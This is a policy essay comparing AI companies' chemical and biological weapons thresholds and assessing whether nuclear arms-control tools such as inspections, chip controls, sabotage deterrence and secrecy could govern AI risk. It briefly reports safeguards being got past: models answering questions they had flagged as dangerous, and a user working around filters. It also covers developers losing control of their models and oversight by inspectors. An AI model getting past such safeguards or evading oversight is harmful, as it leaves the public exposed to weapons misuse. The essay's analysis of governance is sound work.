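A good threshold also needs a measure of whether the protections work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a pair of conditions, one on what the model can do and one on how well its protections work. For example, if a model outscores expert virologists, its filters must stop 99 out of 100 skilled attempts to get round them. Without the second condition, a company could meet its commitment by installing a filter that barely works.

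### The thresholds of three companies

The table paraphrases Anthropic's thresholds from 2026, OpenAI's from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Known weapons | Novel weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon | CB-2: can replace the scarce human expertise needed to develop a new one | Not covered by CB-1 or CB-2 |
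| OpenAI | High: gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the laboratory work through connected equipment without a person | No threshold, only a topic for research |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | Covered by the same level |

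OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline lets it track growth in the total help from AI. If it instead compared each model with the internet of the same year, which includes older chatbots, every new model might seem to add only a little, even if the total help grew enormously. A fixed baseline is harder to test against, however, because a trial cannot easily recreate 2021 conditions for its participants.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to defining risk because it refers to expected harm, but it includes no figure for how much harm is too much. Anthropic's earlier threshold also covered nuclear weapons, according to a press report on the Opus 4 launch that Longterm Wiki reproduced. Companies can do little testing for nuclear weapons risks on their own because the key information is secret.

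### Levels borrowed from laboratories

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 and modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that laboratories use for increasingly dangerous organisms. More capable models would need stricter protections. The comparison is imperfect because laboratories usually know which organism they are handling, while an AI company has to find out what its model can do after building it.

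In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds. The new version puts less emphasis on a yes-or-no verdict and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of a public set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under it. Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The system card released with each new model mainly covers what the model can do, while the Risk Reports also cover the company's security and safeguards.

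An overall assessment is better in principle than a fixed line, because a capable model with strong protections can be safer than a weaker one without any. But an overall assessment is harder to check than a fixed line. Anthropic still uses the old name for some of its protections, and released its newest large models with what it calls "ASL-3" safeguards.

### The decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and treated it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, for reasons summarised in its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The company ran the weapons tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so the results describe the model itself.

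Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because it found the model broadly as capable as earlier models that it had already given that status as a precaution. The decision did not depend on proof that the model could help a novice build a weapon. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly older model, Anthropic had said it was hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold.

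For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on experts. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and experts who tried it on difficult research found that it had the same weaknesses. It struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without the right expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

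Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader protections than CB-1 requires, restricting access to some dual-use biology research. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model with the same CB-1 status, has narrower filters. The labels therefore only partly reflect how dangerous Anthropic thinks a model is.

Assessments of different models also depend on one another. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached CB-2 partly because it was less capable than Opus 5.5, and it used similar reasoning for Haiku 5.5. This saves a lot of testing, but if the experts were wrong about Opus 5.5, the conclusions about the smaller models lose much of their support.

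### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Companies voluntarily give it access to their models. In October 2026, CAISSI and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions on dual-use chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

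More worryingly, models usually answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the ability being tested.

CAISSI's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A new director lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Without them, outsiders can't compare the companies' conclusions with anyone else's.

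Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including in chemistry and biology, often before release. It also depends on the companies' cooperation. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's two purposes is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab will need firm rules to publish findings that embarrass OpenAI and Anthropic, which are to provide up to two thirds of its funding.

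The European Union goes furthest in turning companies' promises into legal duties. Its AI Act imposes obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The July 2025 code requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that explains how they identify and limit these risks. Companies still choose most of the tests and thresholds and must explain their choices, but the code sets no common limit.

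California also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own rules. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company with vague rules may also be harder to fine than one with precise rules, which would give companies a reason to keep their rules vague.

### Who is responsible in Washington

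On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord does not mention nuclear weapons and sets no standard for the auditors to apply.

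Days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, a post Tulsi Gabbard held when she spoke to the Senate in March. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

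The Super Intelligence Force is formally responsible for AI policy, but CAISSI has the expertise in testing models. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften CAISSI's findings to please the industry, while others hope that White House ties will bring it more money and influence. The administration has not explained how it will check that companies comply with the accord.

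Clayton's appointment could help bring in secret intelligence about who is seeking weapons, which RAND's assessment lacked. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that treating AI safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion. If Clayton's group used classified evidence to decide that a model was safe, the public would have no more reason to trust such decisions than it has now.

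The government has its own formal threshold for cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Developers who take part may have to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model that meets the threshold before trusted partners receive it. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outsider would then catch mistakes. The test does not cover biological or chemical weapons, so the companies' own thresholds remain the main ones for those.

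### No stated limit on risk

Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

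All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a given harm that a company will accept. They mostly use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no way to measure them.

A numerical risk limit can determine which safeguards a company needs. As an invented example, suppose ten groups a year try to use a model to make a weapon, and the model's help would raise each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the safeguards stop nine groups out of ten, the model adds about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year. If they stop 99 out of 100, it adds about 1 in 10,000. A company that had promised to keep this added risk below 1 in 5,000 would need the better safeguards, while one that had promised only "appropriate" protections could choose either.

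SaferAI's ratings have limits. The group scored the companies against a model of good risk management that some of its own staff had helped write, and it assessed their written commitments, which may be better or worse than their actual practice. Anthropic has also since replaced its framework.

A more serious reply is that nobody knows the real numbers. As Jackson and colleagues found, current risk models mostly give lower bounds, and a company could pick whichever assumptions put its product under the limit. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't excuse having no limit. A stated tolerance of 1 in 5,000 would let outsiders argue about whether the limit is too high and whether the estimate is honest, which they can't do now.

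### How close the tests are to an attack

Every test of weapons ability is a proxy, and some differ greatly from the real task. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes three new tests that OpenAI used on GPT-6.2. One used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to check whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. Another required it to invent new methods in computational biology. The third measured how much of a laboratory procedure it could carry out alone, but in simulation and on harmless organisms.

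These tests are closer to research than a multiple-choice exam is, and the last one is directly relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold. Doing well on them is still far from making a weapon. A model might predict results well but fail at the physical work, as many novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did even with a chatbot's help. Turner's preprint, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), focuses on this gap between what tests measure and any estimate of real-world risk.

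Proxies can also make a model look safer than it is. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, examined a test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and about $50 of computing at Anthropic's customer prices. A scientist with the right skills earns an estimated $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. If more computing would have raised the score, the test understated the model's ability.

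One response is to define the proxy much more strictly. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, whose trial found uplift only for radiological weapons, proposed "threshold exceedance criteria". These are meant to turn phrases such as "basic technical background" into rules that different companies could apply in the same way.

Under the first rule, participants in a biological trial must have passed at least one college course in a relevant life science but not finished a degree in the field. Participants in a nuclear trial need no prior courses and may have taken at most two in nuclear science. Under the second rule, the attack must be aimed at causing at least 100 casualties and include several stages, such as getting materials, production and avoiding the police. The third rule covers the evidence, including experts' scores for the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of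 each stage, and the standard for material uplift that Amazon applied in its own trial.

Agreeing on these rules before a trial would stop a company from deciding afterwards which result counts. It would also let outsiders compare companies, which they can hardly do now. However, the criteria define material uplift but not acceptable risk, so a company using them would still have to decide how much danger to tolerate. They also deliberately leave out skilled users, so a model could pass such a trial and still help the people most able to build a weapon. Most of the suspicious biology that Anthropic reported in 2026 looked like the work of professionals.

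### Companies that judge themselves

A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong interest in finding it safe to sell, and it also sets the threshold, chooses the tests, picks the experts and interprets the results. Independent checks inside the companies are rare. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined earned no credit for internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

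Anthropic's decisions on novel weapons can depend heavily on a few people. The review of Mythos 5.1 concluded, as Anthropic had, that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2, but found that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic let outside organisations examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as its ability to act on its own, but reported no such check for chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports using unpublished information, so such checks are possible.

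A company can also change the threshold. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its CB-2 threshold from a model that could "significantly help threat actors" to one that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this weakened the threshold, because a model can be very useful to a weapons team without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic described the change as a clarification in its system card but as a revision in the policy.

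In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, described the CB-2 decision as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought the version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the threshold's old wording, that comes close to admitting that the model had crossed it.

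Anthropic could reply that the new wording is more accurate because rare expertise is the main obstacle to building a new weapon. That may be right, since many programmes have failed for lack of skilled people. But a company should make such a change before its models get close to the threshold, or let someone with no commercial interest approve it.

### Precaution in place of proof

Developers take precautions without waiting for their tests to prove that a model is dangerous, which is a good answer to the complaint that the tests prove nothing. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and again with later models at CB-1. Such precautions might prevent a disaster, and if they turn out to be unnecessary, they will have wasted some effort and frustrated some biologists. A rough test that errs on the side of caution can therefore be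 more useful than a perfect one that takes two years.

The argument is strongest when protections cause little disruption. Filters on requests about known weapons affect few customers, but restrictions on dual-use biology can delay vaccine research, and withholding a model altogether could cost a company billions. The more a protection would disrupt research or reduce revenue, the more tempting it is to demand firm proof of danger first. Anthropic declined to say that its models had crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but restricted some biology research anyway. That was probably more protective than the models' classification required, though it leaves outsiders unsure what Anthropic would do if a model did cross the threshold.

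Turning on safeguards early as a precaution also doesn't show that they are strong enough. A patient attacker can still get past a company's filters, as the user with the smallpox-related grant application did. To test the safeguards, somebody has to attack them, count the failures and compare the count with a limit that the company stated beforehand.

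## Can the frameworks built for nuclear weapons absorb AI risk?

People who want a stronger check on AI companies than self-imposed rules often look to nuclear policy, because governments have spent eighty years trying to contain nuclear technology. A nuclear framework can absorb AI risk if it passes four tests. Its legal scope must cover AI. There must be a control point, meaning a scarce item or step that someone can watch or withhold. Someone must be able to detect breaches, and the responses must work on the states, companies or people concerned.

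The main nuclear instruments are inspections under a treaty, deterrence, and restrictions on exports and information.

### The proposal for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders have recently promoted an international body for AI, partly modelled on the IAEA. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice-president, said the company would support a US-led global body that included China (*OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, Claims Journal, 2026). In June AI executives discussed a similar forum with G7 leaders (*AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, Semafor, 2026). In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. He named the IAEA as one of his models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI would benefit commercially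 from a body that distributed its products, but the nuclear system also gives countries access to technology in return for compliance.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers commit to pursuing disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that Klein and Patrick (2024) examined this bargain as a model for AI.

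The IAEA already covers one AI risk, because its inspectors count enriched uranium whether or not AI helped design the plant that made it. But it has no general authority over AI. Under its Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the agency is to promote atomic energy and ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve military purposes. Inspecting AI data centres would require a new treaty.

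A new AI agency could start small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Now 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to the agency, and its inspections can be intrusive.

An AI treaty that copied the NPT too closely would exempt the leading developers from mandatory inspections. The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises open civil sites voluntarily, and two of them, the United States and China, lead in AI. An AI treaty would therefore have to require inspections in the strongest states, which the NPT has never done.

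### Can chips play the role of enriched uranium?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They say that both are hard to make, and that more computing power makes a better model much as more fissile material makes a bigger explosion. They report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and most of the computing power is in large data centres, where inspectors could count the chips.

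Chips have an advantage over uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip could determine which country it is in from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it.

The comparison works best for training a model and is much weaker once the model exists. Suppose training takes 100,000 chips and the finished model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, but a terrorist group needs only one copy. Limits on chips can therefore restrict who makes a frontier model, but they do little to restrict who uses one after it leaks or its developer releases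 it.

Limits on training also weaken as methods improve. Suppose a treaty banned training runs that use more than 10,000 chips for three months, and better methods halved the computing needed for any given ability each year. After three years, a developer could match a banned run with 1,250 chips in the same time. The treaty would have to lower its limit every year, and each cut would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. This is less of a problem for the IAEA, which has used the same figures for decades to judge how much nuclear material might be enough for a bomb.

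Chips also have far more legitimate uses than weapons-grade uranium, so owning them reveals little about the owner's intentions. Chemicals may be a closer comparison, since many ingredients of chemical weapons also have industrial uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an argument that controlling those ingredients is a strong analogy for controlling computing power, and that the inspectors who enforce the chemical weapons ban are a useful precedent.

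### What inspectors could detect

The IAEA has to check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, meaning that declared material is where the state says it is and that the state has no undeclared material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its scheme for checking AI agreements on the same distinction.

For AI, completeness may be the easier part to verify, at least for very large projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. Smaller groups of chips in ordinary buildings would be much harder to spot and would matter more as training became more efficient.

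Checking that a declaration is correct is harder, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and detect traces of nuclear material, but that nothing equivalent exists for an AI model's abilities. Training a dangerous model leaves no residue on the chips for inspectors to find later.

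In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI version of each of 24 IAEA tools and discussed three in detail. The most feasible was a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments, like the one the IAEA refreshes twice a day and its analysts check by hand. Researchers could build it without any government's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies came second because it depends on their willingness to report. The least feasible was a compulsory list of all the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting. She rated it low because no central body has the power to demand such lists, not because counting the hardware would be difficult.

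The easiest tools therefore provide the weakest evidence. A database can list the models a company has announced, but it cannot show whether the company has hidden any.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect data centres. An AI inspector could read a project's code and report only whether the project broke the rules, which would protect the company's secrets. They call this speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, and that could be as hard to arrange as the original agreement.

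### When inspectors find a breach

The IAEA's board can refer a state that breaks its commitments to the UN Security Council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the agency as a model because it has repeatedly caught violations, including discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and undeclared enrichment in Iran in the early 2000s. But the international response failed to stop North Korea, which left the NPT, endured sanctions and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

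An essay in Lawfare argues that anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" has to account for the trouble nuclear and chemical inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage says such an agency would need to know where the biggest data centres are and be able to inspect them. He thinks it could help but could not by itself prevent international crises over AI.

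*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* responds to such doubts by saying that most assessments judge the IAEA remarkably successful. That is fair for the many states that want to comply and want their neighbours to see that they do. AI would test enforcement, the agency's weakest point, because the United States and China can both veto punishments in the Security Council. There might also be less time to respond. A state usually needs months or years to turn a hidden stock of nuclear material into weapons, while someone can copy a finished model in hours.

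### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to control nuclear technology before it spread. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, including uranium mining. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

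The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council because the Soviet Union could veto it there. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

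The plan failed even though only one country had the weapon and the material was rare. The Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign inspectors and end its own programme while its main rival still had the bomb, and the United States was unwilling to disarm first. An AI agreement would raise the same question of who gives up an advantage first, and would also have to cover private companies.

Some current ideas resemble the Baruch Plan. The Lawfare essay describes the "Island" model, from the British investor and official Ian Hogarth, in which a joint international laboratory would research superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in a secure facility. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported something similar. The laboratory could keep such research safe only if everyone else stopped doing it, so the model would need inspectors too.

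The politics look no easier than in 1946. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Donald Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Deterrence through sabotage

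Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the dangerous abilities and neither side could check that the other had stopped. They instead propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from building a superintelligent system because they expect their rivals to sabotage the project. It is a counterpart to mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither attacks. The argument for MAIM has four premises.

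1. A state that got far ahead in AI would threaten its rivals' survival. If it kept control of the system, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals would find out in time. At most AI companies, Hendrycks and colleagues write, a single unknown flaw in the Slack messaging service or the iPhone would be enough for a spy.
3. Rivals could stop the project. They could recruit insiders, corrupt the training, attack the cooling or power supply, or ultimately fire missiles at the data centre. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.
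4. Each state knows all this, so it does not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, although keeping it stable would take work. Each of the four premises is plausible on its own, but deterrence requires all of them to hold at once.

An obvious difficulty is deciding what should trigger a response. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research has no clear moment when a commercial project becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on an escalation ladder, running from spying through hidden sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They also want inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. The ladder would make it clearer how a rival might respond, but not what would provoke it. By their account, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival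 believes the risk is unacceptable, so the most nervous rival sets the limit. If three rivals each had a 10% chance of mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one, and judged independently, the chance that at least one would make this mistake would be about 27%.

Spies may also struggle to judge how close a company is to superintelligence, which is much harder than reading its messages, especially if its staff don't know themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing AI research on their own might make a decade of progress in a year. Rivals would then have very little time to notice, agree on what was happening and act.

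Sabotage might not work either, because a developer could keep copies of a model elsewhere and restart the work after a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the unpredictability of training, because a sabotaged run might look like bad luck. But a developer who blames a software bug does not learn that rivals are willing to attack. To address this, Hendrycks and colleagues say every state should make its readiness to sabotage well known, even if it hides particular operations.

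The threatened punishment is also much smaller than in the nuclear case. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while a state that gambles on superintelligence might lose a data centre and a year of work. Some leaders would accept that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals could threaten other targets too, which strengthens the deterrent but brings the dispute closer to ordinary war between nuclear powers.

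*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises this danger of escalation as an objection. It adds that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, the threat would depend on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Their plan would then depend on a treaty after all, and the United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002.

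MAIM needs no new law, and large data centres give it a control point for as long as training depends on them. Detection is its weak point, and its threat of sabotage can deter only governments with something to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect it to deter terrorists, whom they would stop by controlling chips and models. They also regard the standoff as temporary. Fear of sabotage could persuade states to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse, which is probably the best reason to take MAIM seriously.

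### What export controls have slowed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for several years. Evidence up to late 2026 suggests the controls made these chips harder to get but left several ways around them.

A Chinese company that couldn't import the chips could rent them in a data centre in another country. US Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A company could also have chips made abroad to its own design.

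The US government also approved many sales. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026, including licences for 150,000 chips to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. It is unclear how many of the approved chips reached China. The licences covered Nvidia's H200, which Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, whose listed office near Beijing was empty. Washington is not treating chips like fissile material, since no government sells weapons-grade uranium to its main rival for a share of the revenue.

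A new rule from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed some of these gaps. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's maximum output. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government had just approved more than a thousand times as many chips for direct export. Those 750 chips could run more than 90 copies of the invented trillion-parameter model above at the same time, so the rule limits large-scale training much more than small-scale use.

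The rule also illustrates the detection problem. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns those customers. The system therefore depends on companies investigating their own paying customers. Data centres used for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt from the licence requirement, so someone has to know what the chips are used for.

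Its legal scope is open to challenge too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover renting computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had supported a new law to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one.

The first effects came quickly. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, and that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. So controls can disrupt projects, though we can't tell from a cancelled lease how much worse a company's next model will be.

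Enforcement is slower. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed for suspected chip diversion in 2024, inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025, and was still defending its handling of the case in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States.

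Nuclear export controls benefited from the superpowers' shared interest in keeping bombs from other countries and terrorists. American chip controls target the rival itself, China. According to The Straits Times, Beijing sees many US technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China might guard its own chips if the United States did the same, as the United States once paid to secure former Soviet nuclear material. That seems more likely if both governments concentrate on keeping chips from terrorists and less likely if the United States mainly tries to slow China.

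### What secrecy can protect

Nuclear secrecy covers weapon designs. The closest AI equivalents are research ideas and a model's weights, the numbers set in training. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, partly because its spies had penetrated the American programme, but it has probably kept important details from weaker states and terrorists.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a similarly limited aim for AI. They think protecting models from a superpower's spies could take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, they say, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals. They would settle for security good enough to stop terrorists, as well as insiders who want to publish a model on principle. They also want states to agree never to release the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills.

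Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The rule would not have covered models whose weights anyone could download. A published model is harder to contain than a leaked bomb design, because using it doesn't require a factory or fissile material.

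### Who handles AI arms control in China and the United States

China treats AI partly as an arms-control subject. The Foreign Ministry's arms-control department, which handles nuclear weapons, missiles and non-proliferation, is also formally responsible for AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and that people should keep control of weapons. This gives other governments an obvious office to approach, with staff who understand verification and crisis hotlines. A foreign ministry is less suited to supervising what private developers do at home.

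Reuters found no equivalent office in Washington, where the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies divide the work. For example, BIS published the November chip rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. It was also Treasury Secretary Bessent who described the Shenzhen talks. The Super Intelligence Force may bring more order, but Trump did not set it up to negotiate arms control.

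Even so, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI. Crisis hotlines have transferred more easily than any other nuclear practice because they don't require anyone to count chips or measure a model's abilities, though the two sides must still agree on when to call. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an AI-assisted hack, and who would be at each end of the line.

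### Which AI risks these tools reach

The table gives a judgement of how far each instrument could reach if governments adopted it.

| AI risk | Inspections | Deterrence by sabotage | Export controls and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's project to dominate its rivals | Only if the state admits inspectors | Possibly, with some danger of war | Can slow it |
| A very large training run by a company | Yes, under a treaty that limits computing power | Possibly, if a rival state feels threatened | Yes abroad, but not at home |
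| A model that anyone can download | No | No | Only before its release |
| Private misuse of a company's model | No | No | Barely, because it takes so little computing power |
| A developer losing control of its own model | Partly, by limiting the size of projects | Partly, by discouraging reckless ones | Partly, by limiting who can get that far |

The nuclear tools work best on large, visible projects, especially those that governments run or can stop. They work badly on private misuse of AI because they depend on controlling scarce material, which a criminal using a chatbot doesn't need.

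A developer losing control of its own model is the hardest case to classify. Inspectors could check that a company had kept to a limit on computing power, but they couldn't tell from the number of chips whether the model obeyed its operators. The closer nuclear precedent is the regulation of power stations, in which a national authority licenses each plant, inspects its safety systems and can shut it down. A government could begin that kind of oversight without an agreement between rivals.

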